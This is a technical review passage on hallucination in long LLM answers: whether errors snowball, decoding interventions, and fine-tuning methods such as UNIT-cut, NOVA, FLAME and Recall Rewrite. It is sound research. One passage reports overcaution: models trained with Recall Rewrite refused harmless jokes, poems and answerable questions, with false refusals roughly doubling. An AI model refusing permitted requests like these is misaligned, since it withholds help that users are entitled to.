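If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, about 5.5% of the claims in the first 100 words are false, 10% in the next 100 and just under 11% in the last 300. These estimates are only approximate, because GPT-4o wrote a new biography for each length. But they suggest that accuracy drops early and then levels off, whereas if errors kept multiplying, each stretch would be less accurate than the one before.

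To check whether errors spread, the researchers marked each claim as right or wrong and measured how strongly errors in the same answer were correlated. The correlation was about 0.1 between neighboring claims and close to zero between claims further apart. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.18 between neighbors.

GPT-4o also continued each biography both from its own first sentence and from a version of that sentence with a small planted error, such as giving Harrison Ford's birth date as July 14, 1943 instead of July 13, 1942.

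| Factual precision | First sentence | Second sentence | All sentences after the first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original first sentence | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
| With a planted error | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

Planting an error did not make the later text less accurate. In one case, the altered sentence placed the radio host Mike Trivisonno in Cincinnati instead of Cleveland. GPT-4o's next sentence described his talk show on a station "in Cleveland, Ohio". The continuation also left out his birth date, which GPT-4o had got wrong in the original version.

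Another experiment tested whether a long preceding text makes a model less accurate. GPT-4o wrote about a person's early life and then added 200 words about the person's career. As the early-life section grew from 100 to about 400 words, precision in the career section barely changed (92.50% and 92.26%). This is also evidence that early errors don't keep causing later ones, because a longer first section normally contains more errors.

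Zhao and colleagues instead attribute the errors to a model using up its most reliable facts early, which leaves less reliable details for later. To test this, they had GPT-4o write 800 words about a person's early life and career in two ways. It wrote either a separate 400-word answer on each topic or two answers that each had 200 words on each topic. Precision was 86.02% with one topic per answer and 88.27% with two. When the topics were early life and personal life, the figures were 82.49% and 85.35%.

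So accuracy falls when a model has to go into more detail on one topic, even if the answer isn't any longer. The test doesn't fully rule out that errors spread, though, because an error in a 400-word account of one topic can affect more related claims.

One of the paper's examples also fits the exhaustion explanation poorly. GPT-4o's 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly dates his appointment as chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court to 2009. Its 100-word and 500-word versions both give February 2010, so GPT-4o could produce the right date but didn't do so reliably.

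### The claim after an error in open models

Chakrabarti measured how often false claims follow true ones and how often they follow other false ones. Four Qwen3 models wrote long answers on 401 topics, and a Claude model with web search checked each claim. The table covers only answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims.

| Model | Error rate after a supported claim | Error rate after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference |
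|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

The difference between the two error rates is almost constant from 1.7B upward. The claim that errors snowball faster in bigger models is based on the ratio of the two rates, which rises steadily with size. Above 1.7B, the ratio keeps rising because larger models make fewer errors after a true claim. For the smallest model, the ratio could not have exceeded 1.35, since an error rate of 74% can rise only to 100%.

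A similar caution applies to the decline over a whole answer, because the larger model deteriorated more in relative terms but was still far more accurate at the end. On the same set of topics, the error rate of Qwen3-0.6B rose from 63% at the start to roughly 72% at the end, a relative increase of 14%. The error rate of Qwen3-32B rose from 11% to roughly 28%, a relative increase of 153%.

Topic difficulty may also explain part of the link between neighboring errors. When Chakrabarti included all answers, the ratio for Qwen3-8B was 2.85 instead of 1.71. Leaving out answers that were entirely right or entirely wrong removes only the most extreme differences between topics. Suppose half the remaining answers have an error rate of 15% and half have one of 59%, and that no error affects any other. The error rate would still be about 29% after a true claim and 50% after a false one, just as in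 the table. (Leaving out those answers also removes the longest runs of errors, which lowers the ratio somewhat.)

### What these rates add up to

Suppose for now that the whole difference is causal. Let *a* be the error rate after a true claim and *b* the rate after a false one. If π is the long-run share of false claims, then a claim is false either because it follows a false claim and goes wrong, or because it follows a true claim and goes wrong:

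$$\pi = \pi b + (1-\pi)a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{a}{1-b+a}.$$

For Qwen3-8B, this gives an error rate of 0.29/0.79, or about 37%. If an error didn't raise the risk for the next claim, the rate would be 29%. Propagation would therefore account for about 8 percentage points, or a fifth of all errors.

The error rate also settles quickly. After a true claim, the chance of an error is 29% for the next claim, 35% for the one after that and 36% for the third. An effect that reaches only from one claim to the next can't explain why accuracy keeps falling through a long answer, so something else must contribute, such as the model running out of reliable facts.

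This simple model also makes the two studies comparable, because the correlation between neighboring claims equals *b* − *a*. The correlation is 0.21 for Qwen3-8B, and Zhao and colleagues found 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B, a model of the same size. For GPT-4o, a correlation of 0.1 and an overall error rate of 9% imply an error rate of about 8% after a true claim and 18% after a false one. The ratio of these two rates is 2.2, higher than any in the table.

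So a "weak" correlation can mean that an error more than doubles the risk for the next claim. The harm is still small, because few of GPT-4o's claims are false. In this model, *b* − *a* is also the share of all errors that would disappear if errors stopped raising the risk. For GPT-4o, that share is only about 10%.

Even these shares may be too high. A checker may split one wrong date into a wrong day and a wrong year, which then count as two neighboring errors although the model made only one mistake.

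The result of the planted-error experiment is consistent with these figures. If an error raises the risk of an error in the next claim by 21 percentage points, it causes about 0.27 further errors on average (0.21 + 0.21² + …). GPT-4o's continuations contained about 60 claims, so one planted error would lower their precision by less than half a percentage point. The experiment is good evidence that errors don't spread through the whole biography, but it could easily miss a brief effect of this size.

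### Disagreement with a stronger model

Chakrabarti also tried to reduce errors by intervening while the model wrote. The method compares the model's probabilities at each position with those of a stronger model, usually the largest in the same family. For a possible next token *x*, the disagreement is

$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x),$$

where *p*<sub>M</sub> is the model's probability and *p*<sub>O</sub> the stronger model's. Weighted by the model's own probabilities, the average of δ² splits into two parts:

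$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\delta]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta].$$

The mean gap, 𝔼[δ], is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and the stronger model's. It measures how far apart the predictions are overall. The variance of δ measures how much the gap depends on which token the system draws.

Chakrabarti argues that the variance causes snowballing because a random draw can commit the model to a token to which the stronger model gives a very low probability, and the rest of the answer must then build on it. The variance's share of the average squared disagreement grew from 31% for Qwen3-1.7B to 49% for Qwen3-14B. After the first false claim in an answer, the model's uncertainty about the next token fell back within about one token. The variance took longer, losing half of its increase in three to five tokens, but most of the increase would still be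 gone by the end of a typical sentence.

The intervention reduces the variance and keeps the mean gap the same. It replaces the model's probabilities with

$$q(x) \propto p_M(x)\,\exp\!\big(-\lambda(\delta(x)-\mu)^2 + \nu\,\delta(x)\big),$$

where *μ* is the mean gap. A larger *λ* takes more probability away from tokens whose disagreement is far from the mean, and *ν* is adjusted so that the mean stays at *μ*.

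This invented example uses the earlier probabilities for Ilse Marrow's birthplace and a stronger model that gives Kelderby a fairly high probability. The mean gap is 0.49 and the variance is 0.97. The last column shows the probabilities after the intervention cuts the variance by a quarter.

| Town | Model | Stronger model | Disagreement δ | Model after the intervention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
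| Leeds | 0.40 | 0.10 | +1.39 | 0.166 |
| Kelderby | 0.35 | 0.80 | −0.83 | 0.287 |
| London | 0.25 | 0.10 | +0.92 | 0.547 |

The model now favors London because London's disagreement is closest to the mean. Kelderby loses probability even though it is right. The formula therefore doesn't simply pass on the stronger model's answer, and lower variance doesn't guarantee a truer claim.

In the experiments, however, the intervention greatly reduced errors. The table gives the share of false claims in the rest of the answer.

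| Model | Without the intervention | With the intervention | Relative reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.4% | 21.9% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.6% | 12.8% | 63% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.9% | 8.8% | 60% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 60.6% | 39.4% | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 54.4% | 21.6% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.7% | 11.9% | 74% |

Answer length stayed the same, and the number of claims changed by less than 10%. But each Qwen3 and OLMo result rests on only 20 to 23 answers, and Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. The method also relied on the stronger model throughout, both to find places where the smaller model gave too little probability to the stronger model's top token and to determine which tokens to suppress. Chakrabarti therefore presents the reductions as an upper limit on what this kind of control can achieve, not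 as the results of a practical method.

The results also don't isolate the effect of errors spreading. In answers of about 256 tokens, the intervention changed the probabilities at the 16 to 48 positions where the models disagreed strongly, so it may have prevented many errors unrelated to earlier ones.

A narrower experiment changed only the text between two consecutive false claims, and prevented the second one in 21% to 60% of cases. Because the model had originally made both false claims in every case, trying again without the intervention would sometimes have succeeded too. With Qwen3-8B, 61% to 67% of the next claims were still false after the intervention, compared with 50% of the claims that followed a false one in the earlier measurements. The topics were probably harder than average, but without a comparison group of second attempts that left the text unchanged, we can't tell how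 much the intervention achieved.

### Planted errors and a model's own errors

A planted error may be followed by fewer errors than one the model makes itself. GPT-4o had probably learned that Trivisonno worked in Cleveland, so it could get the next sentence right. A model often makes its own errors on subjects it has learned little about, so its next claim is likely to be wrong anyway. In the test by Sadi and colleagues, where the models had learned almost none of the right answers, they never corrected their own errors in the original answers. These gaps in knowledge would lead to more errors after a model's own mistakes than after planted ones, even if neither kind caused any others.

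How far an error spreads also depends on which fact is wrong. Zhao and colleagues told GPT-4o to make small changes that would not alter the main point of the sentence. A birth date that is wrong by a year affects few other facts in a biography besides the person's age at various events, but a wrong birthplace could affect the school, the first employer and the family's history.

A model's design can also change how strongly a false statement earlier in the text influences it. Sadi and colleagues compared two kinds of model in their test with one false statement among 30 true ones. Pythia models use attention, while Mamba models, which had the same training data, carry information forward in a compressed running state. Pythia-1.4B repeated the falsehood 96% of the time and Mamba-1.4B only 29%. The gap was smaller for the 2.8B models, where Mamba repeated it 76% of the time.

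The token selection method explains less of the disagreement. GPT-4o always took the most likely token, whereas Chakrabarti mostly sampled from the models' probabilities. When five Qwen3 models also took the most likely token on a smaller set of 32 prompts, the ratio was still between 1.43 and 2.14. It was highest for the 4B model, so it no longer rose steadily with size.

### Where errors fall in other long outputs

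Several other studies found more errors later in the output, but accuracy can decline for many reasons. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models for five facts about a topic in one prompt. Accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth. It was 24% after three wrong answers in a row and 57% after four right ones.

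These streaks partly reflect the choice of topics. Half the topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed, so a run of wrong answers is also a sign of an obscure topic. As a better control, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also asked about the same facts separately, and nearly all the models did better. Combining the questions therefore makes the answers somewhat worse, though this comparison can't show whether earlier errors are the cause.

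A model writing a summary doesn't have to rely on its memory for facts, because the document supplies them. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) divided long summaries into fifths and scored how well the source supported each part. When Llama-3.1-8B summarized documents of about 7,000 tokens, the first four fifths scored between 0.73 and 0.75 and the last scored 0.64. In another run at the same length, the score declined gradually from 0.73 to 0.62. Mistral-7B's scores often didn't drop at the end, and scores for summaries written by people dipped in the middle but recovered.

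When Llama summarized the document in separate chunks and then merged the results, the score for the last fifth rose to 0.75. Yang and colleagues link the usual drop to a shift in attention toward the text already written, which occurred in Llama but not in Mistral. That shift would give an earlier error more influence, but it could also make the summary less faithful to the source without any earlier error.

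Errors can also spread from one turn of a conversation to the next. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on law, medicine, research and coding, with a second model asking follow-up questions. Hallucinations became more common in later turns, and the researchers attribute this to error propagation. Since the follow-up questions build on earlier answers, a question can repeat an invented court case or study. Another possible reason for the increase is that later questions may ask for more obscure details.

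The clearest evidence that errors cause more errors comes from a task that doesn't require remembering facts. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) had models rewrite DNA sequences letter by letter, swapping A with T and C with G. No letter of the correct answer depends on any other. The researchers introduced or corrected errors in some earlier letters, then had the model write a later letter again.

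Corrupting the earlier letters lowered accuracy more than correcting them raised it. The share of correct letters in the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten. Accuracy also fell separately with answer length, but almost all of that drop came within the first 67 letters. Logical dependence can't explain this result. The model may have treated its own mistakes as examples of how to do the task.

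*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a similar effect in long series of simple steps. When the researchers raised the share of errors in a model's history, its accuracy at turn 100 fell, even in large models. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models when they reasoned before answering. These tasks repeat the same operation many times, so a history full of errors sets a much clearer pattern than one wrong birthplace in a biography.

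### The missing test of fine-tuning

Zhao et al. and Chakrabarti both studied finished models and did not compare a model before and after SFT, or hard labels with soft ones, so neither study shows that hard-label fine-tuning makes errors spread more. Exposure bias and the snowballing that Zhang et al. observed give reasons to suspect that it does. A direct test would compare a base model with two copies fine-tuned on the same answers, one using hard labels and the other using soft labels from an earlier copy of the same model.

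The researchers would choose people whose birthplace, school and first employer all three versions can name when asked separately. Each version would then continue the same biographies from four different openings:

| Opening sentence | Purpose |
|---|---|
| True birthplace | Gives the normal error rate |
| True birthplace, reworded | Shows the effect of changing the text without adding an error |
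| False birth year | Plants an error with few dependent facts |
| False birthplace | Plants an error with many dependent facts |

All three versions should get the same example biographies in the prompt, since a base model may not otherwise write one. For each version *v*, the spread of the error is

$$S_v = P(\text{later claim false} \mid \text{false birthplace}) - P(\text{later claim false} \mid \text{reworded true birthplace}),$$

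measured on the school, the employer and other facts that depend on the birthplace. If *S* is larger for the hard-label version than for the base model, fine-tuning has made errors spread more. If it is also larger than for the soft-label version, the hardness of the labels is at least partly responsible. Because every version starts from the same error, differences in how often they make a first mistake can't affect the result.

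The later errors would also help show how the first one spreads. Naming a school in the false birthplace would suggest logical dependence or consistency, while unrelated mistakes would suggest unfamiliar context. To compare planted errors with a model's own, the researchers could have all three versions continue from false sentences that the hard-label version wrote.

Such a test would need about 700 independent biographies for each opening to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%. Detecting a 5-point difference in *S* between two versions would take roughly twice as many.

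## What happens when the training targets are changed

Preventing a model's first error is worthwhile whether or not errors spread. If unknown targets cause many of those first errors, removing them from the training answers should reduce false claims even when every label stays hard. Researchers have built at least five methods on this idea:

| Method | Source of the training answers | Test of what the model knows |
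|---|---|---|
| FLAME | The base model, for factual prompts | None: anything the model writes counts as known |
| Evidence Rewrite | The base model, for factual prompts | Each claim in the model's answer must have support in Wikipedia |
| UNIT-cut | The original dataset | The model must give each claim a fairly high probability |
| NOVA | The original dataset | The model's own answers must agree with each other and with the training answer |
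| Recall Rewrite | The original dataset | The model must recall each claim when questioned about it |

### Training on the model's own answers

Lin and colleagues developed FLAME after finding that Llama 2 7B wrote less accurate biographies when they trained it on more accurate ones. They first use a language model to identify prompts that call for facts. They keep the human answers to other prompts, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For each factual prompt, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, they show the base model five similar prompts with human answers, sample ten answers from it, and train on those samples.

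FLAME also has a DPO stage. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to each factual prompt, and a checker scores their accuracy using a search system. Training then favors the most accurate answer over the least accurate one, and also uses the usual preference pairs for helpfulness.

If the base model writes that Ilse Marrow was born in Leeds, the first stage of FLAME puts that error into the training data. Becker and colleagues designed Evidence Rewrite to remove such errors. The base model writes an answer and then expands it. GPT-4o-mini splits the longer version into claims, compares each with Wikipedia passages and writes a new answer from the supported ones. This removes the false claim about Leeds, but it can't detect a correct guess. If the model writes the correct birthplace, "Kelderby", as it does 35% of the time in the earlier example, the claim passes the check even though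 the model doesn't produce it reliably.

### Measuring the probability of each claim

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, keep the human answers and remove the claims that the base model finds unlikely. They call the method UNIT-cut. A low probability can simply mean that the model would have worded the claim differently, so they use a measure that ignores wording, called claim-conditioned probability. For each token *x* of a claim, they take the model's most likely alternatives and have another model judge how each would change the meaning:

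$$\text{CCP}(x) = \frac{\text{probability of alternatives that keep the meaning}}{\text{probability of alternatives that keep or contradict it}}.$$

The claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of these values over its tokens. Of the model's three candidate towns for Marrow's birthplace, only Kelderby keeps the claim's meaning, so its value is 0.35. If the other tokens have values near 1, the claim's uncertainty is about 0.65.

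Wu and colleagues then remove the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the dataset, and a language model turns the rest into a fluent answer. The cut-off is relative, so they remove a quarter no matter how much the model knows.

The measure also depends on the text before the claim. Once "Kelderby" appears, the school's name is easy to predict, so it looks familiar even though the model couldn't have named the school unprompted. UNIT-cut might therefore remove the birthplace and keep Kelderby Grammar School. Wu and colleagues describe a similar problem in arithmetic, where a wrong first step can make a wrong second step look certain. They apply the measure only to prompts that seek information.

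### Selecting whole examples

NOVA, which Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, introduced, keeps or discards whole examples. The base model answers each prompt several times. The researchers measure how much its internal representations of these answers vary, and group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if a separate model judges that each implies the other. The group that best matches the training answer then gives the familiarity score:

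$$\text{familiarity} = \frac{\text{share of the model's answers in the matching group}}{\text{variation among all its answers}}.$$

If 7 of 20 answers named Kelderby as Marrow's birthplace, the top line would be 0.35. Two whole biographies would imply each other only if they agreed on every detail, so long answers probably score low even when the model reliably gets most of their claims right.

Familiarity doesn't measure how well an answer reads or how demanding its prompt is. Si and colleagues therefore also rank the examples by quality, average the two ranks, and train on the top 5%, 10% or 15%. Their tests with LLaMA-3-8B show why both ranks matter. The last column gives results on MT-Bench, which measures how well a model follows general instructions.

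| Training examples from Alpaca-GPT4 | FActScore on biographies | MT-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| 5% chosen for quality | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| 5% chosen for familiarity | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| 5% chosen for both | 50.5 | 64.6 |

The model trained on the last set answered every biography prompt and stated slightly more facts per biography than the model trained on all the data (33.8 against 32.0), so refusals and shorter answers can't explain its higher score. The smaller training set can't explain it on its own either, because the 5% chosen for quality gave a much smaller gain. But three other quality filters did better, scoring 46.7 to 47.2 with 5% of the data, so familiarity may add from about 3 to 7 points. NOVA also changes which prompts the model trains on, so its gains don't come only from removing unknown claims.

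Si and colleagues also examined the 15 worst answers from each model on LongFact, a test of long factual answers. The model trained with NOVA was less confident in its worst answers than the other models were in theirs. Both this model and the standard one were trained on hard labels, so the content of the targets may affect overconfidence too. But 15 answers per model is a very small sample, and the answers differed from model to model.

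### Questioning the model about each claim

For Recall Rewrite, Becker and colleagues use the test described earlier. GPT-5-mini splits the original answer into claims and writes five questions about each one. The base model answers each question twice, and GPT-5-mini judges the answers. A claim stays if at least two questions confirm it and no more than two contradict it. One answer is enough for a question to count as confirming or contradicting, so the same question can count as both.

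The Marrow biography might give these results:

| Claim | Confirming questions | Contradicting questions | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Marrow was born in Kelderby | 3 | 4 | Removed |
| Marrow attended Kelderby Grammar School | 0 | 5 | Removed |
| Marrow's first job was as a reporter | 4 | 1 | Kept |
| Marrow first worked at the Kelderby Courier | 1 | 2 | Removed |

GPT-5-mini then edits the answer to read "Ilse Marrow's first job was as a reporter." If it judges that too little remains, it replaces the answer with a refusal. Unlike in UNIT-cut, the questions about the school don't mention the birthplace, Kelderby, so the birthplace can't reveal the school.

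How strict is this test? Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability *p* each time, independently, and every other answer contradicts the claim. The claim then passes only if both answers are right for at least three of the five questions:

$$P(\text{kept}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(p^2)^k(1-p^2)^{5-k}.$$

| Chance of a right answer | Chance that the claim stays |
|---:|---:|
| 35% | 2% |
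| 50% | 10% |
| 70% | 48% |
| 90% | 95% |

The test roughly separates claims that the model gets right more than 70% of the time from the rest. Kelderby, at 35%, would almost always be removed.

### The comparison on one base model

Becker and colleagues compared four of the methods, but not NOVA, by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base on versions of the same 3,468 examples from OpenAssistant, a dataset with human-written answers. They trained every model on hard labels with the same settings. The supported share excludes refusals and claims that the evidence neither confirmed nor refuted.

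| Biographies of 500 people | Refusals | Supported claims | Supported share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME (SFT stage) | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

| WildHalu, 500 entities | Refusals | Supported claims | Supported share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard SFT | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% |
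| FLAME (SFT stage) | 6 | 7,882 | 73.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 0 | 8,111 | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 7,842 | 80.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% |

Recall Rewrite has the highest supported share on both tests, but UNIT-cut gives clearer evidence that the content of the targets matters. In the biographies, UNIT-cut reduced false claims from about 9,000 to 6,100, while the number of supported claims barely changed and refusals did not increase. A language model had also rewritten the training answers, so some of the gain could come from their style. Style is unlikely to explain all of it, because the supported share also changed in the experiment that varied the share of known claims, where the same model had rewritten all the answers.

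Wu and colleagues found a larger gain when they trained Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on LFRQA, a set of long human-written answers in fields such as medicine and finance. UNIT-cut raised the supported share from 50.2% to 70.5% on biographies and from 73.8% to 88.9% on WildHalu. However, GPT-4o rated the answers as less informative when it compared them with a reference model's answers, regardless of whether they were true. Their score, which is wins plus half of the ties, fell from 15.6% to 10.0% on biographies.

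UNIT-cut raised the supported share in all 32 comparisons across different models and datasets. It made answers less informative in all 16 comparisons with Llama but in only 5 of the 16 with Qwen2.5-14B. With standard SFT, Llama's supported share on biographies was lower with more training data, at 56.5% after training on a tenth of LFRQA and 50.2% after training on all of it.

### Why FLAME did not help

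In the original experiments by Lin and colleagues, the SFT stage of FLAME raised the FActScore of Llama 2 70B's biographies from 44.7 to 49.5. Wrong facts per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, while correct facts fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. With the DPO stage added, the score was 47.9, compared with 42.3 for standard SFT and DPO. But the SFT stage did not improve the score on FAVA, a mixed set of factual prompts (54.4 before and 54.2 after).

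The gradient formula suggests that training a model on its own answers, as FLAME's SFT stage does, mostly preserves its guesses. If a model answers a prompt many times and then trains on all its answers, each token appears about as often as the model already predicted. The average gradient is then close to zero, so the model keeps guessing Leeds 40% of the time. This holds only approximately for FLAME, because its prompts include examples during sampling.

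On this view, FLAME can avoid the harm of training on human answers, but it can't make the model much more accurate than it was before fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues' results fit this. Standard SFT lowered Llama 2 70B's score by 8.4 points, and FLAME recovered 4.8 of them. The 7B model became slightly less accurate after training on its own biographies.

FLAME may have failed on Qwen because standard SFT had done little harm to that model. Becker and colleagues didn't score the base model's biographies, so we can't check this directly. UNIT-cut's success on the same model is consistent with this explanation, since leaving uncertain details out of the training answers can teach a model to say less than it did before fine-tuning.

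The results also depend on the quality of the base model's answers. A 4B model probably knows much less than a 70B one, so more of the claims in its own answers are false. When Becker and colleagues removed the unsupported claims without first having the model expand its answers, the share of claims in the biographies that were supported rose from 34.0% to 37.8%, but the number of supported claims fell by half. Expanding the answers first raised the share to 42.3% and recovered about half of the lost claims.

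### Precision and coverage

Recall Rewrite raises precision partly by making the model refuse and partly by making it say less when it answers. Becker and colleagues compared its biographies with those from standard SFT person by person, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. These figures are calculated from their averages:

| | True claims lost | False claims avoided |
|---|---:|---:|
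| Refusing 252 people | about 1,400 | about 5,100 |
| Writing less about the other 248 | about 1,100 | about 1,900 |

Nearly three quarters of the false claims disappeared through refusals. Recall Rewrite did improve the biographies of the 248 people whom both models described, but by much less than the headline figures. The share of true claims in these biographies rose 8 points, from about 49% to 56%, compared with 20 points over all the biographies.

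The refusals were mostly well placed. For 224 of the 252 people the model refused to describe, fewer than 40% of the standard model's claims were true. For example, the standard model described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won a television talent show. Only one of the 252 refusals, for Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, replaced a biography in which at least 70% of the claims were true. There were more such losses on WildHalu. The model refused to describe the blood thinner Lovenox, although all 21 of the standard model's claims about it were true.

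In some cases, the model trained with Recall Rewrite gave correct information where the standard model invented something. The standard model described Monocle3 as a device implanted in the chest to treat Parkinson's disease, while the Recall Rewrite model correctly described it as software for analyzing RNA from single cells. The base model had therefore learned something about Monocle3, and standard SFT had apparently made that knowledge harder to recall. But the Recall Rewrite model could still guess badly. It gave the Pokémon Glaceon wings and a second type, and only 6 of its 21 checkable claims were true.

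The number of refusals in the training data strongly affects the balance. Recall Rewrite turned 302 training answers into refusals. When Becker and colleagues kept only 100 of them and used the same rule for known claims, refusals in the biographies fell from 252 to 66 and the supported share fell from 56.2% to 43.9%. UNIT-cut had a slightly higher share, 45.1%, and made about 2,000 more supported claims. A stricter rule, which required three confirming questions with both answers right, brought the share back to 49.8%. Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage in biographies therefore comes from teaching the model to refuse rather than from identifying unknown claims more accurately.

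Recall Rewrite also raised the share of supported claims in biographies written by OLMo 3 7B, from 37.3% with standard SFT on the same prompts to 47.3%. However, the number of supported claims was lower (3,730 versus 5,347), and the model refused more often (120 times versus 3).

### False refusals and other side effects

The table shows how often the models refused UnknownBench's unanswerable and answerable questions, calculated from the precision and recall that Becker and colleagues report.

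| UnknownBench | Unanswerable, standard SFT | Unanswerable, Recall Rewrite | Answerable, standard SFT | Answerable, Recall Rewrite |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions with false premises | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Questions about invented concepts | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Questions with nouns replaced by invented ones | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite made the model refuse much more often, but only slightly more accurately. The model caught more unanswerable questions, but its false refusals roughly doubled. Overall accuracy fell by 2 points on the false-premise test and rose by 3 to 4 points on the other two tests.

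The model's average score on four general benchmarks barely changed, from 69.8 to 68.9. Its score for following instructions fell from 57.5% to 54.3%, entirely because it refused 30 of the 541 prompts. Most of these were requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing that needs no special knowledge. The model learned to refuse them from its training data, in which Recall Rewrite had replaced the answers to prompts such as "Tell me a funny joke!" with refusals.

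Those refusals came from mistakes in the rewriting step. In 7 of the 302 training refusals, GPT-5-mini refused even though the test had found no unknown claims. One prompt said that all pizzas are food and that the user had eaten no food, and asked whether the user had eaten any pizza. In another 107 cases, at most a quarter of the claims that required knowledge were unknown. Many of these answers were computer code. Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding refusals when no claim has been removed, which would prevent the most obvious of these mistakes.

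The test of the claims also makes mistakes. About a fifth of the removed claims had no contradicting answer. For example, the test removed a statement about what large language models do because most of the base model's answers used "language model" without "large".

### The price of testing each claim

Running Recall Rewrite on the 3,468 examples cost Becker and colleagues $43.98 in API fees, or about 1.3 cents per example. At that rate, a dataset of a million examples would cost about $12,700. The fees don't cover the computing time the base model needs to answer about 200,000 questions twice each for the small dataset. A second base model would have to answer all the questions again, but it could reuse the claims and questions, which account for two thirds of the fees. UNIT-cut needs no questions, because it reads the probabilities directly from the model.

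### Keeping the claims and flagging the doubtful ones

A gentler change to the targets keeps every claim and adds a warning about the uncertain ones. In UNIT-ref, Wu and colleagues append a section to the unchanged human answer, listing up to ten claims about which the base model is uncertain. If there are more than ten, they replace the list with a statement that the model is unsure of most of the answer. The Marrow biography would still contain "Kelderby", followed by a note that the birthplace is uncertain.

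When the researchers excluded the added section from the comparison, long answers from models trained this way were about as truthful and informative as those from standard SFT. The argument about unknown targets predicts this result, because the model still trains on every unknown claim.

The warnings were of little use for spotting errors. Wu and colleagues averaged the share of false claims the model flagged and the share of true claims it didn't flag. Flagging at random would give 50%, and the models scored 51% to 55% on biographies. They were better at flagging the claims they were uncertain about (57% to 71%), but uncertainty didn't predict errors well. Even with the best possible cut-off, the uncertainty measure would have scored only 58% to 66%.

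One likely reason is that the measure is calculated as if the earlier text were correct. If a model has written that Marrow was born in Leeds, Leeds Grammar School may look like a safe continuation, so the model could flag the birthplace but not the false school.

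## What happens when the loss is changed

Rewriting the training answers takes work and removes some true claims along with the false ones. Researchers can instead keep the answers and change the loss so that the model learns some tokens less strongly than others, but they disagree about which tokens.

### PRISM's risk scores

Xu and colleagues' method, PRISM, combines hard labels, unsupported targets and dependence between sentences. They start from about 266,000 prompts that people sent to chatbots and DeepSeek-V3's answers to them. They extract 3.3 million atomic claims from the answers and record which claims rely on earlier text or on the prompt. Each sentence *j* has a risk score *r*ⱼ between 0 and 1, which is higher when its claims have less support. Xu and colleagues don't explain where these scores come from, although the method depends on them.

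A sentence inherits risk from the sentences it relies on:

$$\tilde r_j = \max\Big(r_j,\ \max_{j' \to j} r_{j'}\Big), \qquad w_j = 1 - \tilde r_j,$$

where *j*′ → *j* means that sentence *j* relies on sentence *j*′. Every token in the sentence gets the support weight *w*ⱼ.

Suppose the three sentences of the Marrow biography have risks of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The result depends on how the annotation links them:

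| Sentence | Own risk | Risk if school and job both rely on the birthplace | Risk if the job relies only on the school |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Born in Kelderby | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Attended Kelderby Grammar School | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| First job at the Kelderby Courier | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

In the last column, the job sentence inherits only the school sentence's own risk of 0.2, because the rule passes risk on only one step. The rule also applies inherited risk to every word in a sentence. When the job sentence inherits a risk of 0.7, so does the word "reporter", although Marrow's occupation doesn't depend on her birthplace.

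The scores measure how well a claim is supported, not whether the base model knows it, so PRISM targets unsupported claims more than unknown ones. A scorer with good sources would give Marrow's true birthplace a low risk, and PRISM would then train the model on "Kelderby" almost exactly as SFT does.

### The penalty on confident tokens

PRISM adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\lambda}{N_{\text{fact}}}\sum_t \alpha_t\,\big[-\log(1-p_t)\big].$$

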